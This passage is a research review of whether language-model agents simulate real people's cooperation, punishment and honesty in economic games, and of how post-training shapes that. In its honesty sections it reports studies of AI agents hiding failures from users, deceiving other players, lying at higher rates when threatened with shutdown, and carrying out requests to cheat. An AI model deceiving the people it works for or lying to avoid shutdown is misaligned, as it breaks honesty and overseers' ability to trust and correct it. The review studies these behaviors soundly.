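| People (benchmark) | 20% to 50% | About 50% | About 15% |

Qwen3-4B never cooperated with a single partner but gave everything to a group, and Qwen3-32B did nearly the reverse. Llama 3.1 8B, which cooperated a little less than people in the Barcelona games, cooperated 94% of the time here. So a tester can't assume that a model that cooperates in one game will also cooperate in another game or under different instructions.

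Much simpler programs behaved more like people. Bin Tareaf tested a conditional-cooperation rule from the older literature in the same public goods game, and its contributions fell from 48% to 7%, much as people's do. An even older learning rule cooperated in 42% of prisoner's dilemma rounds, which is within the human range. All twelve language models fell outside that range.

One of the twelve models matched the human offer in the ultimatum game, and none matched human giving in the dictator game. Average ultimatum offers ranged from 20% to 60%, so some simulated proposers were stingier than people and others more generous.

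#### Adding a punishment rule

SILICA also tested a version of the public goods game in which each player could spend points to make another player lose three times as many. Among people, this option raises contributions because free riders start contributing to avoid the penalty. Among the models, it lowered last-round contributions in four of the nine cases that could be compared, by as much as 53 percentage points.

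The models bought punishment in a median of 97% of runs, but contributions fell most in the models that spent the most on it and did not change in the two models that never punished. A tester relying on one of the four models would conclude that penalties for free riding backfire, which is the opposite of the human result. The tester could then rank the rules wrongly and reject one that works.

#### Memory or calculation?

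To check for memorized results, Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that repeating the famous result would not earn the most points. In the ultimatum game, people tend to reject offers below about a third of the total. In the altered version, a player who rejected an offer received 40 points instead of nothing, so a player who wants the most points should reject an offer of 37 and accept one of 45.

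Bin Tareaf presented each model with fixed offers from 10 to 50 points. Only one, a small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1, set the correct cutoff for accepting offers. Two others moved their cutoffs part of the way to the correct value, and two moved theirs in the wrong direction. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even 10 points when it could have had 40. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, so its cutoff was near the human one, although a higher one was correct given the payoffs.

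A similar sign of memory appeared in a version of the prisoner's dilemma where cooperating always earned more points. Qwen3-32B cooperated in each of the first nine rounds, then defected in 32% of last rounds. Defecting at the end is a well-known pattern in the ordinary game, but here it only lowered the player's score.

#### Wording and order

Bin Tareaf also changed how the tests presented the same information. Swapping the order of the two actions in the prompt lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points and Llama 3.1's by 40, but most such changes made little difference. They had a clear effect in 8 of 71 comparisons, whereas changes to the content, such as a selfish persona or an instruction to reason step by step, had a clear effect in 56 of 111.

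In the naming game, six models agreed on a name almost at once and appeared not to negotiate, but every agent had seen the same ten names in the same order. When Bin Tareaf shuffled the list separately for each agent, most models still reached agreement but took longer, so some negotiation was taking place.

Bin Tareaf grades claims from such simulations as exploratory (true of at least one model in the standard setup), robust (also true across several model families and after changes to the prompt), or transferable (also matching human levels and the way people reach them). Only the finding that groups agree on a name was robust, and none was transferable. Bin Tareaf thinks researchers can use these populations to form hypotheses about how an interaction begins, but not to predict how it develops or what an institution will do. All twelve models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics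 card, so these conclusions may not hold for the strongest models.

### Why the missing decline matters

Other experiments with small models also find no decline in contributions like the one seen in people. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, ran a ten-round public goods game on Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes, using 360 combinations of wording, randomness of the answers and other settings. In the same game, students in St. Gallen, Switzerland, had lowered their contributions by 0.91 tokens a round, from an allowance of 20. The models' average contributions rose slightly at every size. Contributions did not fall as fast as the students' in any combination, and telling the models that it was the last round rarely changed anything.

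Teo also asked the models directly how much they would give if the others gave a stated average. The largest model's answers rose with that average about as steeply as those of human conditional cooperators. The model could describe conditional cooperation, but its group did not show the decline in giving that conditional cooperation leads to among people. The group contained only copies of the model, with no committed free rider to set off a decline.

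Switching from fixed to changing partners cuts human cooperation roughly in half, but none of the five small models tested by Gao and Raffo, two high-school researchers, reproduced that drop. Qwen cooperated in every round under both rules, Gemma's cooperation fell by five points, the largest fall of the five, and Phi's rose from 28% to 50%. Phi cooperated less than people do with fixed partners, but a tester who corrected for that by adding the same amount under both rules would still get the direction of the effect wrong. The study is small, with one 100-round game per model and condition, and its changing partners were agents without memory, but its results for Qwen agree with SILICA's.

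### Reasoning models and newer models

Reasoning models often contribute less than ordinary ones in groups as well. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, players chose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group without sanctions, then decided how much of their 20 tokens to contribute.

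Eight of the nine models were less cooperative than people, who gave 18.3 tokens in a similar experiment. The four ordinary models gave between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, and only Llama 3.3 70B gave more than people did. The five reasoning models gave between 5.4 and 12.6. One of them, o1-mini, gave five tokens or fewer in 69% of its decisions, while the ordinary models never gave so few.

People reached that level mainly by punishing free riders, handing out 1.66 punishments for every reward. All the models rewarded more than they punished, and GPT-4o hardly punished at all. But in one of Li and Shirado's games, where the only way to respond to a stranger's unfairness was to punish it, GPT-4o did so 98 times out of 100. A simulated public can therefore seem harsher when the tester lets it punish but not reward.

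Mixing models reproduces part of the human pattern. Li and Shirado had groups of four play ten rounds of a public goods game. All-GPT-4o groups kept cooperating at a very high rate, while all-o1 groups stayed at around 20%. In groups with two of each, GPT-4o cooperated less and less as it encountered o1's free riding, and overall cooperation fell from 57.5% to below 50%.

Newer models can be more or less cooperative than their predecessors. Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, and their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini and 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3. Model size also matters, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time.

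Affonso compares these rates with the human figure of 37%, but that figure comes from games played once, while the models mostly played ten rounds with an announced end. The opponents also differed, since the nine most advanced models faced only scripted ones, some of which always cooperated or always defected. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after an opponent cooperated and 5% of the time after one defected, so its average depends heavily on which scripts it played against.

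The last round allows a fairer comparison, because Affonso reports that people cooperate 10% to 20% of the time at the end of repeated games. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in that round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in most games up to the ninth round, then never in the tenth. Simulated people based on Claude would therefore cooperate too often at the end of a contract, and those based on Gemini too rarely.

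These results also conflict with earlier ones for the same models. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated 96% of the time in Li and Shirado's one-shot game but never more than 18.5% in any round of Affonso's. The opponents' behavior can't explain the difference, because cooperation was low even in the first round, before they had done anything. Llama 3.3 70B, the most generous model in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, cooperated only 14% of the time after an opponent cooperated in Affonso's game. The studies used different games and prompts, which evidently can matter as much as the choice of model.

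### A realistic average without realistic people

As in surveys, simulated players can come close to people on average and still vary too little. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) used simulated players to repeat a large human experiment in which each player played a prisoner's dilemma with several neighbors at once. In one version, 625 players on a grid had four neighbors each, and in another, 604 players had between 2 and 16. The simulated players saw what their neighbors had done in the previous round before choosing again.

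The researchers tried nine models and continued with Llama 4 because its average was closest to the human one, so its close match on that measure is partly due to selection. Like people, the Llama 4 agents cooperated less and less over the early rounds and then leveled off. On the grid, the agents cooperated 29% of the time and people 37%.

Simulated players' cooperation rates varied much less than people's. On the grid, the standard deviation was 7 percentage points for simulated players and 17 for people. Roughly two-thirds of the simulated players cooperated in 22% to 36% of rounds, while roughly two-thirds of the people cooperated in 20% to 54%. This difference in spread was even larger when the researchers kept changing who was connected to whom, but it nearly disappeared when players had unequal numbers of neighbors.

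On the grid, simulated players who had just defected also responded to cooperative neighbors in the opposite direction from people. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues then replaced a fifth of the players with agents that chose at random. This made some of the group's fluctuations more realistic but didn't fix how players responded to each other. A city would rely on that response if it published each street's recycling rate in the hope that neighbors would copy one another.

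### Which way the bias runs

Many ordinary models are more cooperative or generous than real people in simple games. Most models cooperate or give more than people do in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma and the dictator game, where both face much the same task. In ten-round public goods games, small models often start by contributing as much as people, but become too generous because their contributions don't fall as people's do.

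Reasoning models are often less cooperative or generous than people, and even ordinary models can be less cooperative when players can punish free riders. Affonso's averages are weak evidence of the bias's direction because they compare models in repeated games with people in one-shot games. SILICA's prisoner's dilemma has a milder form of this problem, since its human range comes from many studies rather than one matching ten-round experiment. But most of its models cooperated at least 83% of the time and two cooperated at most 7% of the time, so a somewhat different human range would hardly change the result.

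A tester can't correct for niceness by subtracting a fixed amount, because the size and even the direction of the error depend on the model and the game. An agency that replaced GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini would have seen cooperation in Affonso's games drop by 44 percentage points, even though the public it was simulating had not changed.

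## Are simulated people more honest than real ones?

There is too little evidence to say. Language models often mislead other players in games, and some carry out almost every request to cheat. But the models in these experiments rarely play a person deciding whether to lie, and most of the experiments have no human players for comparison. For the hardship grant, the narrower question is how many simulated claimants would lie about their income for $200, and whether real claimants would do so more or less often.

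### An honest assistant can play a liar

A model's honesty toward its user is separate from the honesty of a character it plays. An assistant that never deceives its user can still write a convincing con man if the user asks for one. A model that hides its failures from its user could also play every benefit claimant as scrupulously honest. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) observed AI agents hiding failures in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, where they gave the agents 200 tasks with obstacles such as broken tools.

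The simulation also has to let the character lie. Workers in the LLM Economist can't hide income, so their perfect tax compliance isn't evidence of how honest the model or real taxpayers are.

Even when simulated people are able to lie, the prompt can determine whether they do. One prompt in *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* (2026) tells the model to play a liar who always says what is false. Real cheats lie when it benefits them, but a poor claimant who followed this prompt would report a high income and lose the grant. And if an agency told 50 of its 1,000 simulated claimants to cheat, it would get about 50 false claims because it had chosen that number itself.

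A better test gives the character a reason to lie and leaves the choice open. *AI-LIEDAR* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives models goals that conflict with the truth, such as selling a product with a known flaw. Most of the prompts mention reasons for and against lying. Six models, all from 2024 or earlier, talked to a customer or citizen played by GPT-4o. Every model was fully truthful less than half the time, although the rest includes vague and incomplete answers as well as outright lies. Models sometimes lied even when the prompt made honesty the top priority. The study didn't put people in the same roles, so a human salesperson might have been more or less truthful.

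Giving simulated people a chance to cheat is a better test of their honesty than asking whether they would. People tend to give the respectable answer to such questions, which psychologists call socially desirable answering. Peng and colleagues' digital twins were less accurate on questions with a socially desirable answer, and they supported taxes for healthcare more than the people they were modeled on did. But supporting a tax in a survey is different from declaring all of one's income, and a simulation could match people's survey answers perfectly and still get the number of false claims wrong.

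### How much people lie

To measure lying, economists have people roll a die or toss a coin in private, report the result, and collect more money for a better one. Nobody can catch an individual liar, but the reports of a large group show roughly how much lying went on. Suppose 1,000 people each toss a coin and receive $1 if they report heads. About 500 of them should see tails. If only 380 report tails, about 120 of those 500 lied:

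$$\text{share who lied} = 1 - \frac{\text{tails reported}}{\text{tails expected}} = 1 - \frac{380}{500} = 24\%$$

The calculation assumes that nobody who tossed heads reports tails. It also needs a large group, because ten honest people can easily toss seven heads.

The example matches the average result in *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019), which combined 90 studies with 44,390 participants. In the coin game, people would earn an average of 50 cents if they were all honest and $1 if they all lied whenever it paid. Real people earn about 62 cents, so they give up roughly three-quarters of what they could gain by lying.

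People differ a lot in how much they lie. Many are honest, and some lie only a little. In die-roll experiments, people report more fives than a fair die would produce, although a six pays better. Abeler and colleagues report that when people toss a coin repeatedly, fewer than 1 in 20 always claim the winning side. Raising the possible gain from a few cents to $50 hardly changes how much people lie on average, but a $200 grant is well outside that range.

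People also lie less when a lie would look suspicious. In one experiment by Abeler and colleagues, participants drew from an urn and reported whether they had won. When the chance of winning rose from 10% to 60%, the share of losers who claimed to have won rose by almost 30 percentage points. In another, people exaggerated less when a computer recorded the true result. Abeler and colleagues conclude that people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest.

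If the agency raised the grant's income limit so that most applicants qualified, a false claim would stand out less and more people might make one. Simulated claimants who lied as often as real ones under the old limit, but didn't care about looking suspicious, wouldn't show that increase.

Estimates of how many people lie are less certain. Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, in *The Truth About Lies*, put the share of people who lied at 52% in die-roll experiments and 30% in coin-flip experiments. They also found signs of publication bias, so the published studies may not represent all those that researchers ran. After adjusting for other differences between the studies, the share who lied was 15 percentage points lower in field experiments than in laboratory ones.

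*Meaningless Means #3* (Joe, Leif and Uri, 2023), a post on the research blog Data Colada, objects that these averages depend heavily on which experiments researchers happened to run. One project, in which participants could win only a chocolate, counts 48 times in the coin-flip average because it had 48 groups of participants. Counting it once would raise the average from 30% to 35%.

The die-roll estimate has a different weakness. It relies on how few people report the lowest result, which nobody gains by falsely reporting. In one experiment, 60 students each tossed a coin four times and reported the number of tails. About four should have had no tails, but none reported this, so the analysis counted all 60 as liars. In their reply, Gerlach and colleagues corrected several errors and arrived at estimates of 50% for die rolls and 30% for coin flips.

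Lying can be much rarer in other settings. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), participants saw the die on a computer screen and earned between 1 and 6 cents a roll. When they reported the results themselves, 95% were honest about all ten rolls. Human benchmarks for the share of people who lie therefore range from about 5% to 50%, and a tester who picks one from the wrong setting could make a simulated population look too honest or too dishonest.

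### Models that can gain by misleading others

AI agents in a sustainability game made many false statements without being told to lie. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (June 2026) had 20 agents, all running on GPT-5 Mini, build up industry and armies while drawing on a shared stock of natural resources. In some versions, each agent could announce whom it would attack in the next turn, if anyone. Of these announcements, 44% were false, rising to 65% when the prompt said that lying was allowed.

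The 44% figure probably overstates lying, because it also counts agents that made an honest announcement and then changed their minds. In most of the false announcements, the agent made a threat and then either didn't carry it out or attacked a different target. Agents promised peace and then attacked in only about 0.4% to 2% of announcements. When agents could see how truthful their neighbors had been, they broke promises of peace less often, but the overall rate of false announcements stayed about the same.

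Economists use the term "cheap talk" for announcements that bind nobody and don't directly affect payoffs. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models on six one-shot games with such announcements, including a public goods game. Each model saw every player's announcement, including its own, and then chose its action in private. On average, the models broke their own announcements in 56.6% of cases, usually without any sign in their written reasoning that they were aware of breaking a promise.

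However, the researchers wrote the announcements. A model that is told it promised five tokens and then gives none is behaving like a free rider, but unlike a claimant who invents an income, it did not choose to make a false statement.

The game in *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, November 2026) is closer to the grant because one player knows something that the others don't. Four agents stood outside four rooms, three with food and one "death room", and only one agent knew which room was deadly. An agent alone in a food room earned 2 points, two sharing one earned 1 point each, and three or more earned nothing. An agent that entered the death room lost a point. The informed agent could keep quiet, so that a rival might enter the death room, or warn everyone and still try to get a food room to itself.

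Eight current models each played the informed agent 49 times. They deceived the other players in 73% of games, with rates from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. Casey and colleagues define deception broadly enough to include silence. Grok mostly stayed silent or went along with a plan that put another player in the death room, while the two Claude models usually proposed the death room to another player. The models would therefore rank differently if only active deception counted.

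Deception fell sharply in six of the eight models when all the players knew that one of them had the information. This resembles the human tendency to lie less when a lie would look suspicious. But telling the informed agent that the room was permanently fatal changed the behavior of only one model. No people played the game, so we can't know how they would have responded.

A model's honesty can also depend on what is at stake. *Lying to Win* (2026) reports results for nine sets of objects, in which the deception rate was zero without a threat and between 17% and 83% when the model was threatened with shutdown. That threat is a poor stand-in for a claimant's wish to get $200. A model could be honest in ordinary games and deceptive under threat of shutdown, and neither result would show how it would play a person who is short of money for rent.

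These experiments show that models can mislead others without being told to, so they are not simply too honest to play a cheat. The experiments don't show whether simulated people are more or less honest than real ones, because the models played the games without portraying particular people, and none of the games had a human comparison group.

### Cheating on request

Köbis and colleagues gave people and models the same task. Participants wrote instructions for a human or machine agent that would report ten die rolls for them. Some asked for full cheating, with a six reported every time. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98% of these requests, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%. About half of the human agents refused, even though they were paid to comply.

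In a second experiment, participants earned money by sorting numbers and owed a 35% tax on the earnings they declared, which went to the Red Cross. The models carried out about 60% of requests to cheat fully by declaring nothing. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of full-cheating requests across the two experiments. Köbis and colleagues suggest that the models were more cautious about tax than in the first experiment because tax evasion breaks a well-known norm.

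These results don't prove that simulated people cheat more than real ones. In the delegation study, a human decided to cheat and the model only had to obey, whereas a simulated claimant has to make that decision itself. The models also overwhelmingly complied when the instructions asked for an honest report, so the same model can look almost perfectly honest or almost perfectly dishonest, depending on what the user asks for.

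In a policy test, small choices in the prompt could therefore determine the fraud rate. The agency may get almost no false claims if it tells simulated claimants to "answer truthfully", and a great many if it tells them to get as much money as they can, but neither result would be a forecast of real fraud.

A warning on the claim form could have a similar effect. Köbis and colleagues found that the best way to stop models from cheating was to end the user's instructions with a sentence strictly prohibiting false reports. Many real forms carry such a sentence, which a model may obey as an instruction but a person may see as small print. A simulation could therefore make a cheap warning look as effective as actually checking claims.

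The study also suggests that real people's honesty may change as they hand more paperwork to machines. When participants delegated their die-roll reports by setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", only about 15% chose full accuracy. A benchmark based on people who filled in their own forms could therefore overestimate the honesty of people who delegate, even if the simulated claimants matched it.

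### What a direct test would need

To find out whether simulated people are more honest than real ones, researchers would have to give both groups the same task, reward and freedom to lie. The model would play a person with a job and bills to pay, and nobody would tell it whether to cheat. None of the model experiments above does all of this. Su and colleagues gave models a motive and a choice but didn't compare them with people. Köbis and colleagues made that comparison but told the agents what to do.

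The die-roll experiment seems an obvious place to start, since so many people have already done it. But the result of a simulated person's roll has to be in the prompt, so the tester can see every lie, which may affect the model's answers. The fairest comparison would be with human experiments in which the researcher can also see the true result, and people lie less in those.

Even a good match on die rolls would be weak evidence about fraud, where the sums are larger and a false claim can lead to prosecution. There is even less direct evidence on simulated tax evasion and benefit fraud. The light scheme is cheaper only below 75 false claims per 1,000, and these experiments don't show whether real claimants would stay under that level.

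## Why do the models differ from people, and can training or prompting undo it?

Prosocial bias is often attributed to post-training, on the theory that human raters prefer nice answers and so teach models to be nice, but the evidence that post-training makes models more cooperative is weak. In some repeated games it makes them less cooperative. There is strong evidence that it makes them worse at predicting people in many tasks. The main remedies all have clear limits, and none reliably turns a model into a realistic population.

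### What people write down

A base model learns from text, where some kinds of people appear far more often than others. Bian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, counted job titles in Google Books. Professionals, such as engineers and teachers, make up 52.2% of mentions but 10.4% of the world's workers, while people in farming and elementary jobs make up 1.7% of mentions but 40.2% of workers. When eight language models invented characters for a simulated conversation, between 27% and 62% of the characters were professionals, and at most 6.4% had farming or elementary jobs. If the welfare agency let a model invent its simulated claimants, few of them might need a $200 grant.

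Text may also make models cooperative. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had four post-trained models play 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves. The prompt told each player to maximize its own total payoff. When they had to answer in one word, the three larger models still cooperated in every round, while the smallest, Llama-3-8B, almost always defected. Cooperating can raise a player's total payoff in a repeated game, but the payoffs don't explain this result, because the three larger models cooperated only 36% to 52% of the time when "Cooperate" and "Defect" were renamed "Circle" and "Square".

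Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also compared the post-trained Llama-3-8B with its base model. They used the logit lens, which estimates the answer a model favors after each layer of its network. By the last layer, the base model favored cooperation almost completely. The post-trained model also leaned strongly toward cooperation in its late layers, but the last layer moved it back toward defection. In this pair, the cooperative tendency came from the text the base model was trained on, and post-training weakened it. The comparison covers only one pair of models and one game.

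*Same Method, Different Task* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) offers a more general explanation. A model that learns to predict text never gains or loses anything from the events it describes, so it can describe a free rider without having any reason to be one. In the experiment, 540 agents drew supplies from a shared store. In one version, an agent that drew too little used up its reserves and had to leave the game. This risk changed the strategies of two of the three models, but no agent in any version became a free rider, and between 22% and 32% of the agents with reserves ran out. Downes and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can't settle the question. The program granted every request in full, so no agent's withdrawals affected the others and none could free-ride.

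### What raters prefer

In preference training, raters score alternative answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce high-scoring answers without moving too far from the base model. For the standard method, the ideal result is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(x)\, e^{\,r(x)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}(x)$ is the probability that the base model gives answer $x$, $r(x)$ is the answer's score, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the base model. Suppose a base model playing someone who has just been cheated forgives half the time and retaliates the other half. If forgiving scores one point more and $\beta$ is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of forgiving by $e^2$, or about 7.4. The model then forgives 88% of the time and retaliates 12% of the time, so even a moderate preference among raters can make a common human reaction rare.

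In PRISM and UltraFeedback, two public datasets of scored answers, Bian and colleagues found that the answers raters preferred were more positive in tone. They also had the eight models chat in groups. These conversations were more positive and more repetitive than those between real people, and contained less disagreement. In a further test with one model, the tone became more positive as groups grew beyond five members. Bian and colleagues call this picture of society a "utopian illusion". A city that simulated a public meeting this way might wrongly conclude that few people oppose a new bus lane.

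Bian and colleagues acknowledge that they found only a correlation between the raters' taste and the polite conversations. Raters also mostly judge answers to users' questions, and a model that has learned to write friendly answers won't necessarily share money in a game. The conversations had no goal and nothing at stake, so they don't show how the same characters would behave if the bus lane took away their parking spaces.

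### What reasoning training rewards

Reasoning training rewards a model for reaching correct answers, for example in mathematics. The textbook answer to the one-shot prisoner's dilemma is to defect, which may be why many reasoning models cooperate so little. Reasoning can also reduce cooperation without further training. Llama-3-70B cooperated in every round of Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's game when it answered in one word, but almost never when prompted to think step by step first.

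Reasoning also seems to reduce politeness. In the simulated conversations, the two reasoning models were less positive than the others, and OpenAI's o3 came closest to real people's tone. But reasoning can also make a model too selfish, as it did in the games.

### Predicting what people did in repeated games

Researchers can find out what post-training changes by comparing a post-trained model with its base model. The method has to work for both, and base models are poor at following instructions. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, therefore showed each model the record of a real game up to the point where a person had to decide, followed by an unfinished line for the decision, instead of having the model play.

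A language model continues a text by giving a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Suppose it gives "accept" a probability of 54%, "reject" 36% and everything else 10%. Its prediction that the person will accept is then

$$\frac{0.54}{0.54 + 0.36} = 60\%.$$

Shapira and colleagues collected such predictions from 120 pairs of models for 10,050 human decisions. The people had bargained over money, decided whether to believe a seller, negotiated a price, or played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game. For each pair and type of game, the better model was the one whose predictions correlated more strongly with people's decisions. The researchers dropped a comparison if either model gave too little probability to the permitted answers, or if neither predicted well. This left 235 of 480 comparisons, and the base model was better in 213.

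| Decisions | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated games | 213 | 22 |
| Bargaining, first round only | 32 | 61 |
| Bargaining, later rounds | 82 | 4 |
| One-shot games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The prompt format doesn't explain the base models' advantage. They still won about five to one when both models in a pair received the same plain text, and when both received the chat format designed for the post-trained model. But post-trained models were better at predicting decisions made without any history, including the first rounds of the same bargaining games.

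Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training makes models predict what people should do rather than what they do. In a simple one-off decision, those are often similar. Over many rounds, people also bluff, retaliate and hold grudges, and post-trained models predict this less well than base models do. All the people in the repeated games were playing against language models, although most didn't know it. The study also covers only models whose developers have released both the base and post-trained versions, which excludes the leading commercial chatbots.

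What people "should" do can mean what raters approve of, which may be kindness, or it can mean the textbook solution to a game. The evidence from one-shot games concerns the second meaning. Post-trained models' predictions were closer than base models' to the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could gain by changing only their own. In the prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium is for both players to defect, so a model can move closer to it by becoming less nice.

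### Psych-201

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, made a similar comparison on a much wider range of tasks. They assembled Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. A model reads each transcript and predicts every response from what came before it. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual response. The penalty is 0.51 for a probability of 60%, 0.69 for 50% and 2.30 for 10%, so confident mistakes receive large penalties.

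The base model predicted better in almost every comparison. On average, predictions were worse by 0.11 standard deviations after training to follow instructions, by 0.14 after reasoning training and by 0.07 after training to process images. These effects are very small, since psychologists usually call an effect of 0.2 small, but they appeared in all three model families that Binz and colleagues tested.

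The gap between instruction-following models and their base models is wider in newer generations. In the Qwen family, it rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models improved over the same generations, so a newer chatbot doesn't necessarily predict people worse than an older one did. But it loses more of what its base model had learned about human behavior.

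One possible cause is overconfidence. A post-trained model might identify the most likely response but give it a 95% probability when only 60% of people choose it. Binz and colleagues found that overconfidence can't be the whole explanation, because post-trained models were also worse at identifying the most likely response.

The two studies seem to disagree about simple decisions, because Binz and colleagues found some loss from post-training in every area of psychology they examined. The studies' methods may explain the difference. Most transcripts in Psych-201 include the person's earlier responses, so the dataset contains few decisions without a history. Overconfidence also raises the logarithmic penalty but has little effect on correlation.

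### Does post-training make models nicer?

Neither study answers this question. Shapira and colleagues' main measure is the correlation between a model's predictions and people's decisions, which can't detect a constant prosocial bias. Suppose people cooperate 20% of the time after being cheated and 60% of the time otherwise. A model that predicts 60% and 100% is far too nice, but its predictions correlate with people's decisions exactly as well as those of a model that predicts 20% and 60%. Binz and colleagues' penalty rises when a model is too nice, but also when it is too selfish. The largest losses they found were in reasoning and in language tasks, such as deciding whether "bunkpunk" is an English word, which have little to do with generosity.

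*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested cooperation directly in seven families of small models. It compared three versions of each model: the base model, the same model after training on example answers, and the same model after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played seven games against one another for 200 rounds. In one game, a three-player version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player could give up some of its own payoff to benefit the other two. The table shows how often the models cooperated in two of the games when they could see the last 40 rounds.

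| Version | Public goods: high return | Public goods: low return | Prisoner's dilemma: high benefit | Prisoner's dilemma: low benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60% | 57% | 54% | 54% |
| After example answers | 43% | 34% | 16% | 13% |
| After preferences or rewards | 42% | 31% | 12% | 9% |

Post-training made these models less cooperative, and most of the drop came from training on example answers, before the training on raters' preferences. The base models' cooperation rates hardly changed when cooperation became less worthwhile, so their high rates may partly reflect insensitivity to the payoffs. Including 40 past rounds in the prompt instead of two reduced cooperation by about 8 percentage points after training on examples and by 11 after the later preference training, compared with 1 point in the base models. The amount of history in the prompt can therefore change how cooperative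 a simulated population looks.

One-shot games give some support to the usual explanation. In a single round of the public goods game, models contributed about 9 percentage points more often after training on preferences or rewards than after training on examples alone. The difference disappeared in repeated play. No people played these games, so Liu and colleagues show how post-training changes cooperation, but not which version of the models is closest to people.

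Post-training can make models more or less generous. *Social Priors* (2026) reports on models trained with either prosocial or antisocial data. In a trust game, one model sent a stranger $2.30 before this training. It sent $3.40 when trained on the prosocial data and $1.10 when trained on the antisocial data instead.

The claim that post-training causes prosocial bias is therefore too broad. It may still be true of chatbots such as GPT-4o, which are often too cooperative in one-shot games, but outsiders can't test this because they have no access to the base models.

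### What happens inside the model

Researchers can also change a model's generosity without retraining it. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the post-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B play the dictator game. The model gave away 46.4% of its money by default, 49.1% when told to be generous and 22.1% when told to be selfish. People give about 28%.

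Zhang and colleagues then compared the model's internal activity under the generous and selfish prompts. They used sparse autoencoders, which break this activity down into many features, some of which correspond to recognizable ideas, such as an equal split. They identified the 2,048 features that differed most between the two prompts. To check whether these features affected giving, they kept the generous prompt but gave some features the values recorded under the selfish prompt. Changing 328 features that were more active in multistep reasoning reduced giving by 10.3 percentage points, while changing 328 chosen at random from the rest of the 2,048 reduced it by 0.6 points.

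The researchers combined the most relevant features into a single adjustment that can make the model more generous or more selfish. The adjustment also affected other games. In the trust game, the model normally sent 16.4% of its money, but it sent 43.2% when adjusted toward generosity and 2.8% when adjusted toward selfishness. The adjustment had almost no effect on its answers to three puzzles unrelated to sharing.

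The dial makes simulated people more or less generous, but no single setting would make this model match real people in both games. It would need to be more generous in the trust game, where it sends less than the roughly 50% that people send, and less generous in the dictator game, where it gives more than people do. The study also doesn't show which stage of training created these features.

### Using a base model

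The simplest remedy is to use a model without post-training. Shapira and colleagues' results support this for predicting how people will respond to one another over many rounds, as when the same people pay a tax every year after seeing who gets audited. Post-trained models were better at predicting one-shot decisions, and a hardship grant that people claim only once is more like those.

Base models are also hard to use. When Shapira and colleagues loosened the rigid answer format, the total probability that base models gave to the permitted answers fell from about 90% to below 10%. A base model can't easily play a claimant if it doesn't reliably choose one of the options.

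Predicting one decision is also easier than simulating a whole population. Shapira and colleagues gave the models the real events that led up to each decision, as did Binz and colleagues. A new policy has no such history, so each simulated person has to respond to what the others have done, and an early mistake can affect every later round. When Liu and colleagues let models create their own history, the base models cooperated much more than the post-trained ones. An agency that switched to a base model to make its simulation more realistic could therefore get a population that is too cooperative.

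### Fine-tuning on human choices

Developers can also train a model to imitate people. The best-known example is Centaur, introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. Its developers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a dataset of 10.7 million choices from 160 experiments and the smaller predecessor of Psych-201. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on tasks outside its training data and found an average improvement of 0.28 standard deviations. This is at least twice the loss they found from any of the usual kinds of post-training, so further training doesn't have to make a model less human.

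In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) show how much the result depends on the task. They trained 14 smaller models, with up to 14 billion parameters, on the same data. On experiments from the training collection, all 14 predicted new participants' behaviour better than the best untuned model did. On 18 new experiments, only three did. Larger models were clearly better on the new experiments, but size made little difference on the familiar ones. Good results on familiar experiments therefore don't show that a fine-tuned model will predict responses to a new benefit rule.

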